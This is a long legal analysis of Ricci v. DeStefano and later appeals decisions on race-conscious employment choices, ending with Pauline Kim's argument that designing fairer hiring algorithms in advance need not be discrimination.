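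Race clearly made the difference, because the city would presumably have certified the same tests if the groups had scored equally. But the city did not sort individuals by race. All 56 candidates who passed lost their results, including 15 who were Black or Hispanic. Brodin argues that an employer that fears a test has misjudged Black candidates is acting because of the test's defects. He also notes that Kennedy first writes that the city acted "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white," but by the end of the opinion calls the racial results only the "predominant rationale."

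Kennedy next asked what could justify such a race-based decision. The firefighters' lawyers said that avoiding disparate impact could never justify it, or at least could do so only if the employer was already breaking the disparate-impact rule. Kennedy rejected the first position because Congress had banned disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, and the second because employers who had to be certain of a violation before acting would hardly ever act. The city and the federal government said an employer's good faith should be enough. Kennedy thought this would encourage employers to throw out sound tests at the slightest sign of a racial gap, or to keep throwing out results until they got the racial balance they wanted.

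Kennedy chose a standard between these positions. Before an employer intentionally discriminates to avoid a disparate impact, it must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. He took the phrase from constitutional cases, including Justice Powell's opinion in *Wygant*. A FindLaw column pointed out soon after the decision that nothing in the text of Title VII requires this standard.

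Kennedy did find some support for it elsewhere in the statute. Section 703(h) lets employers act on the results of professionally developed ability tests that they do not use to discriminate. He also pointed to the ban on adjusting scores by race, reasoning that discarding a whole test to get a better racial mix goes further than rescoring it. That comparison is debatable, because discarding a test moves nobody ahead of anyone else, whereas rescoring moves particular people up the list because of their race.

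Finally, Kennedy applied the standard to New Haven. Everyone agreed that the pass rates were unequal enough to begin a disparate-impact case. Kennedy wrote that this gap obliged the city to take a hard look at its tests, but was "far from a strong basis in evidence" that the city would lose. The city could still have won at the two later steps, on whether the tests were job-related and whether less discriminatory alternatives were available.

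On job-relatedness, he relied on the care IOS had taken in studying the jobs, drawing its questions from approved sources and dealing with complaints about particular questions. Vincent Lewis, a retired Black fire captain from Michigan and the only outside witness who had gone through the tests in any detail, told the board that the questions were relevant. The city had also never asked IOS for the technical report its contract provided for.

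The city proposed three alternatives. The first was to count the oral test for 70% of the score, which would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid. The second was banding, which he rejected because adopting it after seeing the results would have violated the ban on adjusting scores. The third was an assessment center. Kennedy thought Hornick's brief remarks did not show that one was available in 2003, and Ricci had told the board that the department would need several years to develop one.

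The U.S. Supreme Court therefore ruled for the firefighters on their Title VII claim without sending the case back for a trial. Kennedy added that if Black firefighters now sued over the tests, the city could answer that it had a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-treatment suit for refusing to certify the results. Brodin reports that a Black firefighter later brought a disparate-impact suit.

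Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Clarence Thomas, agreed with Kennedy but also doubted the city's motives. A politically powerful pastor had lobbied against the results, and the mayor had decided to disregard them even if the board certified them. Alito thought a jury could find that the city's real purpose was to please Black voters. The dissenters answered that the board had made the decision, and that both members who voted against certification had sworn they believed certifying the results would violate federal law.

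### Two meanings of "expectation"

Kennedy used the word "expectation" for two different things, and his opinion does not separate them.

Sometimes he meant the candidates' reliance on the test. He wrote that examinations like New Haven's "create legitimate expectations on the part of those who took the tests," and that some firefighters had invested "substantial time, money, and personal commitment" in preparing. Near the end of the opinion, he wrote that the candidates had competed on the city's terms and that many had studied for months at considerable expense, which made the injury "all the more severe."

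This kind of expectation depends on what the employer announced and what the candidate did in response, not on race. A firefighter who did not study has a weaker expectation than Ricci. If the city had canceled the results because someone had leaked the questions, Ricci's months of study would have been just as wasted, but he would have had no claim under Title VII. Reliance on a test therefore cannot be what makes discarding it unlawful. This is consistent with Kennedy's statement that the injury arose only "in part" from the candidates' expectations.

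Elsewhere he wrote of an employee's "legitimate expectation not to be judged on the basis of race." This expectation comes from section 703(a), so every candidate has it, including one who did not study. The plaintiffs who had scored too low for promotion had it as much as those at the top of the list. If the city violated this expectation, Ricci would have had a claim even without the books and the tapes, though they help to show how much he lost.

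However, Kennedy wrote that an employer may not invalidate test results in this way once it has established the process and made its selection criteria clear. A statutory right should not depend on an employer's announcement, so the announcement must add something. Perhaps Kennedy thought that nobody has won or lost while an employer is still choosing a test, whereas afterwards every candidate has a score that the employer can take away. Even after the test, though, the New Haven board saw lists of races and scores without names.

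The opinion can therefore support either a narrow rule covering people who prepared for an announced test or a broad rule covering anyone an employer judges by race. The difference matters to people who never took such a test, including applicants screened by software.

### Designing a test before giving it

Kennedy wrote that employers may still try to ensure that all groups have a fair chance to apply for promotion and take part in the process. Before giving a test, they may consider how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race," and may invite comments on whether it is fair.

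New Haven had done some of this. IOS considered race when it oversampled minority firefighters, and Kennedy counted the oversampling in the tests' favor. So he did not think every use of race in designing a test was discrimination, but he did not say how far a designer may go. Asking more Black officers what their job involves is different from choosing a test because more Black candidates are likely to pass it. The passage is also not part of the holding, which Kennedy limited to the strong-basis standard directly afterward.

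At oral argument, Justice David Souter raised a practical difficulty with a rule that depends on timing. Brodin quotes him as saying that a city "is not in the testing business" and is unlikely to know how the results will turn out. By the time it sees a disparity, it is too late to change anything. This is a serious problem for an employer using a new test. It is less of an excuse for New Haven because minority candidates had passed the city's 1999 examinations at half the white rate, as Brodin also reports. The city could have reconsidered its methods before it hired IOS.

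Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion in full but wrote separately that the decision "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court must ask whether the disparate-impact law is constitutional. He noted that Title VII sometimes requires employers to act because of race, when they would otherwise be liable for a disparate impact. If the Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, he reasoned, it surely forbids the government to make employers do so.

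Scalia did not think it mattered that the law stops short of requiring quotas. An employer that designs its hiring practices to produce the same result as a quota is still discriminating, he wrote, "just one step up the chain." This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's passage on design, at least where the designer aims for a particular racial outcome. Scalia saw one possible defense of the law, as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. But he doubted it would work, because an employer can be liable even if it proves that its motives were innocent. No other justice joined this concurrence, but the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 took up the same question.

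### Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, began with the fire department's history. In the early 1970s, Black and Hispanic people made up 30% of New Haven's population but 3.6% of its 502 firefighters. Only one of the department's 107 officers was Black. By 2003, after a lawsuit and a settlement, 30% of the firefighters were Black and 16% were Hispanic, but still only one of the 21 captains was Black.

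Ginsburg said that the white firefighters deserved sympathy but "had no vested right to promotion," and that nobody else had been promoted ahead of them. She was right on both points. The rule of three let the city pass over even the top scorer, and everyone could compete again. Brodin cites several decisions in which courts held that a place on a promotion list gives no vested right. One, a 1980 federal appeals court decision, concerned a white police officer whose department had passed him over despite his rank on the list.

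The majority did not need to find that the candidates had a vested right, because section 703(a) protects even candidates who have no claim to the job. Brodin's complaint that the Court turned test scores into entitlements is therefore overstated. Under Kennedy's rule, the city could still have discarded the scores for a reason unrelated to race, or if it had strong enough evidence against the tests.

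Ginsburg had a better argument against the candidates' reliance. She wrote that Kennedy's reasoning "puts the cart before the horse," because a candidate's expectation is only as legitimate as the test it rests on. If a test fails to identify the best officers and needlessly keeps out Black candidates, nobody is entitled to benefit from it, however hard they studied. Kennedy partly accepted this, since his rule lets an employer override the expectation once it has a strong basis in evidence. Their real disagreement was over how sure an employer must be. Ginsburg would have required only good cause to believe that the test could not be justified as a business necessity.

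She thought New Haven had ample cause. The 60/40 weighting came from a two-decade-old union contract, and nobody had checked whether it identified good officers. Fire officers must lead people and make decisions under pressure, and multiple-choice tests measure those abilities badly. Legel had admitted that the examinations did not try to assess "command presence." In a 1996 survey, nearly two-thirds of the cities that responded used assessment centers in promotions. Cities that still used written tests typically gave them a weight of 30%, half of New Haven's figure. A representative of Black firefighters told the board that minority candidates in nearby Bridgeport had done better after that city gave more weight to the oral test.

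Ginsburg also cited testimony that candidates had unequal access to study materials and help. Some reportedly had the books before the city issued its list, while others waited a month and a half, half the study period, for back-ordered copies. Many white candidates had relatives in the fire service who could lend materials and help them prepare, and most minority candidates did not. If this testimony was accurate, high scores partly reflected a head start. Ricci's effort was still real, but the testimony weakens the claim that all the candidates had relied on the same fair process.

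Ginsburg also warned that the new standard would in practice make employers prove their own violations. Kennedy denied this, but his handling of the evidence gives her warning some support. Hornick's testimony and Bridgeport's experience suggested that better methods existed, and courts normally leave such disputes for trial. The Supreme Court also usually lets lower courts apply a new standard first, but Kennedy applied this one himself and found no dispute that required a trial. The decision therefore shows that a large racial gap and a few critical remarks from a rival consultant are not a strong basis in evidence, but it gives employers no example of what would be.

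### The majority's silence about Johnson

Kennedy's opinion cites neither *Johnson* nor *Weber*, although Ginsburg had raised *Johnson*. She argued that if an agency may prefer a woman for a particular job under an affirmative action plan, a city may surely decline to use a doubtful test, since declining prefers nobody. She added that the Court in *Johnson* had asked only whether the agency acted reasonably, and had not mentioned a strong basis in evidence.

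The facts about expectations in *Ricci* are in some ways more favorable to the employer than those in *Johnson*. Paul Johnson lost the post he wanted to another candidate, while the New Haven firefighters lost their test scores and could try again. Like Johnson, they had no absolute entitlement to promotion. Brennan's reasoning in *Johnson* suggests that this lack of entitlement should settle the matter, in which case the firefighters' expectations would have carried no weight.

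The majority could have pointed to several differences between the cases. New Haven had left itself less choice than Santa Clara. The Santa Clara director had seven candidates for one job, while New Haven had ten eligible candidates for eight lieutenant posts, so most of them stood to be promoted. The firefighters had also spent months preparing for a test whose contents and weighting the city had already set, whereas Johnson's score came from an interview.

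Timing is probably the most important difference. Santa Clara's agency adopted its plan about a year before it advertised the dispatcher's job, so Johnson competed under rules that already allowed the director to consider sex. New Haven's candidates competed under rules that ranked them by score, and the city brought race into the decision after it had seen the results. This fits Kennedy's remarks about announced criteria and about design before testing. But some tension remains, because Kennedy also assumed that any decision made because of race needs a defense, and he did not say whether a valid affirmative action plan would count as one.

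He may not have had to, because New Haven's only defense before the U.S. Supreme Court was that it had acted to comply with the disparate-impact rule, and Ginsburg said that the case did not involve affirmative action. The city might have had grounds for a plan. Brodin reports that 22% of lieutenants were Black, and captains came from the lieutenants, so 21 captains chosen in proportion would have included four or five Black officers instead of one. But the city had not adopted such a plan before the tests, and it did not defend its decision on that ground. *Ricci* therefore leaves open whether an employer with both an affirmative action plan and a suspect test must meet Kennedy's standard or the more lenient one in *Johnson*.

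## How appeals courts decide whether Johnson or Ricci applies

The majority in *Ricci* never mentioned *Johnson*, so lower courts have had to decide which decision governs when an employer takes race or sex into account. The choice can determine the outcome, because under *Johnson* the rejected candidate has to prove the employer's plan invalid, while under *Ricci* the employer has to meet the strong-basis-in-evidence standard.

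Only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, so appeals courts have looked for a rule that separates cases governed by Johnson from those governed by Ricci. By 2015, two of them had adopted one, in cases about New York school custodians and American diplomats.

### Backdated seniority for 63 custodians

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided *United States v. Brennan* in 2011. The case is named after John Brennan, one of the custodians, not the justice who wrote *Johnson*.

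New York City employed more than 900 custodians to manage the upkeep of its schools and paid them more in larger buildings. According to the opinion in *United States v. Brennan* (FindLaw), a 1993 survey found that 92% of the permanent custodians were white and more than 99% were men. The qualified labor pool was about 20% Black, 19% Hispanic and 8% female. The Justice Department sued in 1996, alleging that three civil service exams had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants and that the city's recruiting also kept out women and Asian applicants.

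The city settled in 1999, giving permanent posts and backdated seniority to 63 people who were Black, Hispanic, Asian or female, most of whom the agreement listed by name. Some had failed one of the exams, and others had never taken one. Seniority determined the order of layoffs and broke ties when custodians with similar performance ratings wanted to transfer to the same school, so the backdating moved other custodians down the list. A group of existing custodians, nearly all white men, sued. The trial judge, who ruled before *Ricci*, applied *Johnson* to their Title VII claim and upheld most of the awards, but not the layoff protection for people who had not been victims of discrimination.

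The Second Circuit held that he had used the wrong precedent. It ruled that after *Ricci*, *Johnson* and *Weber* cover "at most" forward-looking plans that benefit all members of a racial group or sex. An employer that instead gives benefits to particular people to make up for an earlier disparate impact must satisfy *Ricci*.

The court took this distinction from two Supreme Court cases about what judges may order after a discrimination suit. In *Firefighters v. Stotts* (1984), a judge had stopped Memphis from laying off Black firefighters under its seniority rules, so the city laid off or demoted white firefighters who had more seniority. The Supreme Court held that a judge may award seniority only to actual victims of discrimination. In *Local 28 v. EEOC* (1986), it upheld a goal of 29% nonwhite membership for a sheet metal workers' union that had long excluded Black and Hispanic workers.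 Four justices explained that such a goal helps a group and doesn't entitle any individual to anything, so the people who benefit need not show that they were victims.

The Second Circuit thought the same distinction explained why Kaiser and Santa Clara County won and New Haven lost. Kaiser and the county had set rules for future selections, while New Haven, by discarding its results, had in effect given the particular Black firefighters who took the test another chance at promotion. This account of New Haven's decision is unconvincing, because the city's board saw scores without names and promoted nobody. The custodians' settlement and the discarded exam are more alike in their timing, since both employers changed the outcome after seeing whom their existing rules favored.

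Ruben Miranda's case shows why the court was uneasy about the settlement. The city hired Miranda, who is Hispanic, after he passed one of the exams that allegedly discriminated against Hispanic applicants. A plan for all Hispanic custodians would have included him. Instead, the city later put the 63 ahead of him in seniority, and he lost school transfers to some of them.

### How strong a claim the custodians needed

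The people defending the awards argued that *Ricci* applies only when specific candidates would otherwise have been entitled to specific jobs. No custodian was entitled to a particular transfer. The Second Circuit rejected the argument, relying on Justice Kennedy's phrase about an employee's expectation not to be judged by race. The court held that an employer upsets that expectation when it takes away either "conditional entitlements" or absolute ones because of race.

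The white custodians and the Justice Department, which by then defended only part of the settlement, argued instead for a stricter test than *Ricci* where an employer overrides seniority rights in a union contract. The court rejected this too, saying that the union's grievance procedure was the place to enforce the contract and that *Ricci*'s standard is the same whether or not a contract exists.

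Under this ruling, a candidate does not need a firm claim to a job to invoke *Ricci*, and a contractual claim does not make the employer's task harder. This favors the broad reading of Kennedy's opinion, in which the relevant expectation comes from the statute rather than from months of study.

The court also defined a strong basis in evidence more fully than Kennedy had. It requires more than speculation, a few scattered remarks or fear of a lawsuit, but less than proof that the employer would probably have lost. Courts judge it by what the employer knew when it acted. New York also needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that each recipient was a victim of the exams or the recruiting, and that the award only put that person where he or she would otherwise have been.

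The Second Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this standard. The Center for Individual Rights, which sided with the white custodians, reports that the government settled rather than produce the evidence. So the case, like *Ricci*, gives employers no example of evidence that was strong enough.

### A hiring plan at the State Department

Four years later, the appeals court for the District of Columbia considered a plan that did look forward. The Foreign Service, the State Department's corps of diplomats, usually hires outsiders at junior grades and promotes from within. It could hire an outsider directly into a middle grade only if the department certified that no internal candidate could fill the vacancy. From 1990 to 1992 the department waived this requirement for minority applicants. They went through the same selection process as other outsiders, and the department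 turned down most of them at the preliminary review.

William Shea, who is white, joined at a junior grade in May 1992. He sued, saying he would have started at a higher grade if he had been a minority applicant, and argued that *Ricci* had displaced *Johnson*. Srinivasan (2015), writing for the court in *Shea v. Kerry*, rejected that argument.

He gave three reasons. First, a lower court has to follow a Supreme Court decision that directly covers its case, even if a later decision seems to undermine it. Second, Kennedy had started from the premise that New Haven's action was unlawful unless the city had a defense, while *Johnson* is about whether a plan breaks the law in the first place. Third, Kennedy had limited his holding to employers that act to avoid or remedy a disparate impact, whereas the State Department had acted to open jobs to minorities and undo a pattern of segregation.

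The point about premises is the weakest because it describes how the justices organized their opinions more than any difference between the employers. Graebner considered Diane Joyce's sex as openly as New Haven considered race. The point about precedent is sound, but it applies only to lower courts. The Supreme Court could still decide that *Ricci* and *Johnson* conflict.

The court then applied *Johnson*. Of the 655 members of the Senior Foreign Service, the top ranks, 631 were white. Srinivasan required evidence that discrimination had caused the imbalance and found it in these numbers and in testimony to Congress about bias in the department going back to the 1960s. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which the same court had rejected a hiring plan for the District of Columbia's fire department. Black firefighters already made up 37% of that force, compared with 29.3% of the relevant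 labor pool, and the District denied that it had discriminated.

The waiver did not match the imbalance exactly. It covered every minority group at three grades, but at the lower two only Native Americans and Alaska Natives were underrepresented. The department answered that officers learned the skills for senior posts in those grades. Srinivasan accepted this and compared the waiver to Kaiser's training program, where Black workers' share of places also exceeded their share of the local workforce.

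### The burden on other officers

Srinivasan considered what kind of loss the plan caused and how many people it affected to decide whether it unnecessarily trammeled white officers' interests. Like Justice Powell in *Wygant*, he thought hiring preferences were less burdensome than layoffs, because they spread the loss widely and no applicant is absolutely entitled to a job. The department hired only qualified people and ended the plan in 1993. White outsiders could still apply with a certificate, and white officers already in the service could still be promoted to the middle grades.

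He also relied on the program's small size. The department told the court that it had hired only sixteen people through the plan in three years. The Foreign Service then had 3,523 officers at the middle and senior grades, so the hires were equal to less than 0.5 percent of that number. He concluded that a plan with so small an effect could not have trammeled Shea's rights very much.

That comparison probably understates the burden, because Shea wanted one of the middle-grade jobs open to outsiders, and most of the 3,523 posts were already filled. The opinion does not give the number of outsiders the department hired at those grades, but if it was only twenty, sixteen would have been most of the openings.

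The method also differs from the one in *Johnson*, where Justice Brennan looked at what Paul Johnson himself could claim and what he lost. Srinivasan estimated the effect on white officers in general, and no one could say which of them, if any, would have had one of the sixteen jobs. Shea had not applied for a middle-grade post. The court let him sue because he said he would have applied if the department had stopped considering race, and because the government had waited too long to object.

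Shea lost partly because of how his lawyers had handled the case. Under *Johnson*, the department only had to offer evidence that, if true, would make the plan valid. Shea then had to disprove it. The trial judge had excluded Shea's statistics, and Shea did not appeal that ruling. Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result but wrote that he was uncertain what any of the key terms meant, including "manifest imbalance" and "unnecessarily trammels."

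### Form or purpose

Srinivasan cited the Second Circuit as having reached the same conclusion about *Johnson*. Both courts kept *Johnson* in force, but they distinguished it from *Ricci* in different ways. The Second Circuit looked mainly at whether the employer set rules for a whole group in advance or changed results for particular people afterwards, while the D.C. Circuit looked mainly at the employer's purpose.

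The two approaches usually lead to the same precedent. They could differ if a company threw out a finished ranking because it wanted a more integrated workforce, with no thought of a lawsuit. The Second Circuit would presumably apply *Ricci*, since the company changed an outcome it had already seen. Under Srinivasan's reasoning, the company could at least argue for *Johnson*, because it was not trying to avoid disparate-impact liability. The approaches could also differ if an employer adopted a preference for future applicants only because it feared being sued.

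The Second Circuit's approach is harder to evade because an employer can usually describe its motives more favorably but cannot easily change the date it saw the results. It would also be odd to hold New Haven to a stricter standard for worrying about breaking the law than for simply wanting more Black officers.

### Why a new test is different from a discarded one

Other employers changed a test to reduce its racial effect and won in court. In the 1990s Nassau County, on Long Island, redesigned its police entrance exam to reduce the disadvantage to minority applicants. Public Personnel Law's *Reverse discrimination* (2010) reports that 25,000 people applied and that the county counted only nine of the exam's 25 sections. Sixty-eight white, Latino and female applicants sued, and the Second Circuit ruled against them in 1999. Zhang's *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (2010) summarizes the decision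 as finding that race had certainly influenced the exam, but that the county gave and scored it without regard to race.

The court distinguished a wish to help Black applicants do better from a wish to harm everyone else. It held that designing an exam to reduce its adverse effect on Black applicants is not "in and of itself" a racial classification. Hayden and the other plaintiffs had also failed to show that the new exam disadvantaged them as a group.

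In New Haven's case, one Second Circuit judge thought *Hayden* and an earlier decision, *Bushey*, had settled the matter in the city's favor, because he read them as allowing a public employer with a serious disparity to take "facially neutral, albeit race-conscious, actions." The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the city the next year, so *Hayden* cannot be read that broadly. In the custodians' case, the Second Circuit itself said that *Bushey*, which had let New York State adjust minority officers' scores on a prison promotion exam, was no longer tenable. *Hayden*'s narrower point about design fits Kennedy's remark that employers may consider how to make a test fair before giving it. But an employer that chose which sections to count after seeing how each racial group had done on them would be much closer to what New Haven did, even if it then scored everyone alike.

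Mark Maraschiello had a stronger complaint than Hayden because he had already earned the highest score on the old test. He was a white police captain in Buffalo, New York, who took the exam for inspector in September 2006. The city certified the resulting list that December. As in New Haven, it could promote any of the top three candidates, but it had no vacancy for most of the next year and a half.

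Meanwhile, the city was replacing the exam. In October 2006 it hired a psychologist, Nancy Abrams, to review its police promotion tests, partly because of past discrimination suits. She found that the state agency that wrote the tests hadn't updated its study of the jobs in nearly thirty years. She also found that multiple-choice questions were a poor way to measure qualities like the ability to take command. The city then commissioned a new test with written and oral parts from Industrial/Organizational Solutions, the company that had written New Haven's exams.

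Candidates took the written part of the new test in February 2008. Maraschiello chose not to take the test. An inspector retired on March 18, and on April 16 the city replaced the old list with a new one. The job went to Patrick Reichmuth, another white man, who had ranked second in 2006 and first in 2008.

Maraschiello argued that the city should have filled the vacancy from the old list during those four weeks, and that it had waited so it could use a test it had adopted for racial reasons. In *Mark Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department*, Wesley (2013) rejected this argument for the Second Circuit. He acknowledged some evidence that the city partly wanted more racially balanced results. But the city objected to the test itself rather than to a particular set of scores, and it had spent more than a year preparing the replacement.

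Maraschiello, like Frank Ricci, had relied on an announced exam, and he had earned the top score. He still lost, which supports the view that reliance alone does not make a change of test unlawful. The city also gave him most of what he could expect from the old exam, since he was eligible for promotion for over a year and state law required eligibility lists to last between one and four years. New Haven's candidates never had a valid list. Every candidate on both Buffalo lists was white, so the change of test did not move the job from one race to another.

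The city hired Abrams about a month after Maraschiello took the exam, so the timing was less clear-cut than the result suggests. If Buffalo had hired her because of the racial pattern in the resulting list and then canceled the list at once, his case would have looked much more like *Ricci*. Wesley did not limit *Ricci* to discarded exams, so an employer that speeds up a new test to get rid of an unwelcome list would still be taking a risk.

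### Diversity as a reason

Even a forward-looking plan can fail under *Johnson* if its purpose is not permitted. In 1989 the school board in Piscataway, New Jersey, had to cut one teacher from a high school's business department. Education Week's *Court Knocks Justice Dept. Out of Race-Bias Case* (1995) reports that Sharon Taxman, who is white, had the same seniority and qualifications as a Black colleague. The board kept the colleague to preserve racial diversity.

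The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for Taxman by eight votes to four in August 1996. According to Education Week (1996), Judge Carol Los Mansmann wrote that the board had violated Title VII as *Weber* and *Johnson* interpret it, because its purpose was not to remedy past discrimination. The case went to the Supreme Court as *Piscataway School Board v. Taxman*, but civil rights groups paid to settle it in November 1997.

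Taxman lost her job, the most serious loss on the scale from hiring to layoffs. But she and her colleague were tied, so her claim to keep the job was no better than her colleague's. She won because of the board's reason for breaking the tie.

The Third Circuit considered diversity again in March 2026, in a case about a police promotion. In 2019 Christopher Massey, who is white, was deputy chief of police in Bergenfield, New Jersey, and was running the department when the chief retired. The borough council instead promoted Mustafa Rabboh, a Muslim captain of Arab descent, to chief. Its members conceded that they had considered Rabboh's race and religion. One testified that he thought Rabboh would be a better chief partly because "he's a minority." Massey testified that the borough administrator had told him the decision was "all about race."

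The council gave several reasons for its choice, including Rabboh's interview, his five-year plan and diversity. In *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, Bove (2026) wrote for the court that the "naked invocation of a diversity preference" is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. The court sent the case to trial without finding the borough liable. Bove wrote that a jury might decide that the council members' remarks about diversity were innocent.

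Massey sued under New Jersey's discrimination law and the equal protection clause, so the decision does not directly interpret Title VII. But the state law's key wording is the same, and the court followed the Supreme Court's *Ames* decision in interpreting it.

The council also pointed to the police department's equal opportunity policy. Bove repeated Srinivasan's statement that a valid affirmative action plan is not discriminatory. But New Jersey case law requires a plan to identify an imbalance, explain the basis for that finding, and set a goal and standards for reaching it. The copy of the policy in the record did none of this, and the council had no evidence that its members had followed the policy when they chose Rabboh. Bove did not have to decide whether a better plan would have protected them. He added that the Constitution permits a public employer to use racial preferences to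 cure an imbalance only if earlier intentional discrimination caused it.

The Bergenfield council was free to choose either man. Similar discretion helped the agency in *Johnson*, but it did not help the council, which had no valid plan. An employer's discretion can reduce the burden that a lawful preference places on other candidates, but it does not give the employer a lawful reason to prefer someone.

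### What separates the cases

No court uses the factors below as a checklist, and some of the factors overlap. Timing has mattered most in deciding which precedent applies, while purpose has mattered most in deciding whether a plan is valid under *Johnson*.

| Factor | Facts that help the employer | Facts that help the candidate | Weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | It adopted the plan or began the new test before the vacancy (*Johnson*, *Maraschiello*) | It changed an outcome after seeing whom its rules favored (*Ricci*, *Brennan*) | Heavy, above all in the Second Circuit |
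| Announced criteria | The existing rules allowed the preference (*Johnson*, *Shea*), or everyone could take the new test (*Maraschiello*) | It departed from a test or seniority order already in place (*Ricci*, *Brennan*) | Heavy, but hard to separate from timing |
| Reliance | The candidate never sought the post (*Shea*) | The candidate spent months preparing for the test (*Ricci*) | Light by itself: Maraschiello had the top score and lost |
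| Named losers | The loss is spread over many possible applicants (*Shea*) | A particular person loses a job or seniority (*Taxman*, *Brennan*) | Moderate: Paul Johnson was an identifiable loser, and the agency still won |
| Discretion of the appointing officer | The officer may choose any of several qualified people (*Johnson*) | The rules leave little choice (*Ricci*) | Light without a valid plan (*Massey*) |
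| Remedial purpose | The plan corrects an imbalance linked to past discrimination (*Shea*) | The employer wants diversity for its own sake (*Taxman*, *Massey*) | Heavy: a plan without it fails |

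## The view that designing a fairer algorithm in advance is not discrimination

In the appeals cases, employers did better when they changed their methods before filling a vacancy than when they changed results they had already seen. The developer of a screening algorithm makes its main choices before anyone applies, so it seems to be in the safer position. Some scholars therefore argue that a developer may consider race or sex while designing a fairer tool, and that an employer who uses the tool has not discriminated against anyone.

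Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She writes about race because American courts are most suspicious of its use. She was responding to scholars who also wanted to protect race-aware algorithms but assumed that the algorithms discriminate. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) defended them mainly as voluntary affirmative action under *Weber*. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang looked for a justification in constitutional cases on government contracts.

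Kim thinks a court should first ask whether a particular design step is disparate treatment at all, and that these scholars were wrong to start elsewhere. If the step isn't disparate treatment, the employer doesn't have to justify it.

If a rejected white applicant sues and the court assumes that the algorithm discriminates, the employer needs an affirmative action plan that satisfies *Weber* and *Johnson*, which many companies don't have. If the court first asks whether the algorithm discriminates, as Kim does, the applicant must prove that he lost the job because of his race. Kim worries that requiring employers to have such a plan would discourage them from checking their tools for bias.

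### Knowing about race and deciding by race

Kim distinguishes between considering race when designing a procedure and using race to decide about a person. Her main employment example is *Duffy v. Wolle*, decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. An employer advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants, then hired a woman, and a man who had wanted the post sued. The national search had probably reduced his chances, but he had no evidence that the employer based the choice on anything except qualifications. The court held that having to compete against a larger pool "does not state a cognizable harm."

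She draws the same line for public employers. Courts do not apply strict scrutiny when the government asks about race in the census or when police include race in a suspect's description. Justice Kennedy, who wrote the *Ricci* opinion in 2009, wrote in a 2007 school integration case that districts could consider race when choosing sites for new schools and drawing attendance zones, because doing so does not sort individual students by race.

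*Duffy* is an imperfect analogy for redesigning an algorithm. The employer in that case brought in more candidates and then compared them all in the usual way, whereas a developer who redesigns a model changes how candidates are compared. *Hayden* is closer because Nassau County changed its police exam and still won the case.

When Kim wrote, no court had ruled on race-aware model building. *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023) cites an earlier scholar's observation that firms are unwilling to be the test case for diversity practices.

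### Which design steps Kim thinks lawful

A developer first chooses what the model will predict, and Kim thinks it is clear that the developer may consider racial effects when making this choice. She cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that picked out patients for extra medical help. The algorithm's designers had used medical spending to measure need. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When the researchers predicted chronic illness instead of spending, the model was similarly accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially. An employer might likewise predict a direct measure of output instead of managers' ratings.

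She also thinks a developer may correct the data. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. Dropping those ratings might reduce some white applicants' chances, but they had no right to an advantage from biased records. The developer may also gather more data on a group that the records cover poorly, or oversample it, as New Haven's consultants did with minority firefighters.

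The law is less clear when a developer uses racial data only in training. Kim approves of removing a feature for a reason beyond its racial effect, such as that it records irrelevant high school activities or reflects customers' stereotypes. She is unsure about software that keeps removing features automatically until the racial gap is small enough. She thinks such a method becomes more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it aims at proportional results and ignores everything else.

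Keeping race out of the finished model does not make it lawful. A hostile developer could use racial data in training to find proxies for a group and exclude its members. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives the example of a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but penalizes people who take more paternity leave.

Kim's most contested claim is that a model may sometimes use race when it scores people. She borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in which one group's culture steers its most talented students toward engineering and another's toward finance. A model that rewards finance degrees in everyone will underrate talented engineers. With data on each applicant's group, it can give the degree the right weight for each. Kim argues that this need not be disparate treatment, because race does not determine anyone's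 result and the change may help or hurt people in either group.

She is much more doubtful about methods that guarantee proportional outcomes, such as selecting the top tenth of each racial group or altering scores until the groups do equally well. Courts would probably see these as quotas, and they may also violate the ban on adjusting scores.

Kim thinks that after a company starts using a model, it should check the results by race and may change or abandon the model if it has an unjustified racial effect. The exception is a case like *Ricci*, where people had prepared for an announced test. She considers such cases highly unusual because most algorithms rely on existing records.

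Designing a model in advance is therefore not enough for Kim. She would still expect a court to reject a quota that a developer wrote into a model long before anyone applied. Her main concern is whether race determines individual results.

### No correct ranking to restore

Kim denies that there is an original, merit-based ranking for race-aware design to disturb, though people who object to such design often picture one. Before a model can rank anyone, someone has to decide what counts as a good employee, which records to use, how to handle missing information and which kind of model to train. Reasonable developers will decide differently and get different rankings.

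Small choices in building a model can also change individual results. Models can perform equally well overall but disagree about many individuals, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Emily Black and Matt Fredrickson found that removing one person from the training data changed other people's results with "surprising frequency." Andrew Estornell and colleagues found that results varied with the random sample used for training, even when the data and the learning method stayed the same. If a company interviews 50 people, an applicant might come 45th under one model and 55th under another that is just as accurate, and she has no better claim to the first result than to the second.

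Kim uses the same point to answer an argument about causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the way to test whether something caused a decision is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A rejected applicant could apply this test by changing the race in his file and running the model again. Kim thinks this is the wrong comparison because it is people who discriminate, not algorithms. In Kim's view, the court should instead ask what would have happened if the designers had not considered race, and nobody can say which of many possible models they would have built. The applicant can show at most that his chances fell, as they did for the man in *Duffy*.

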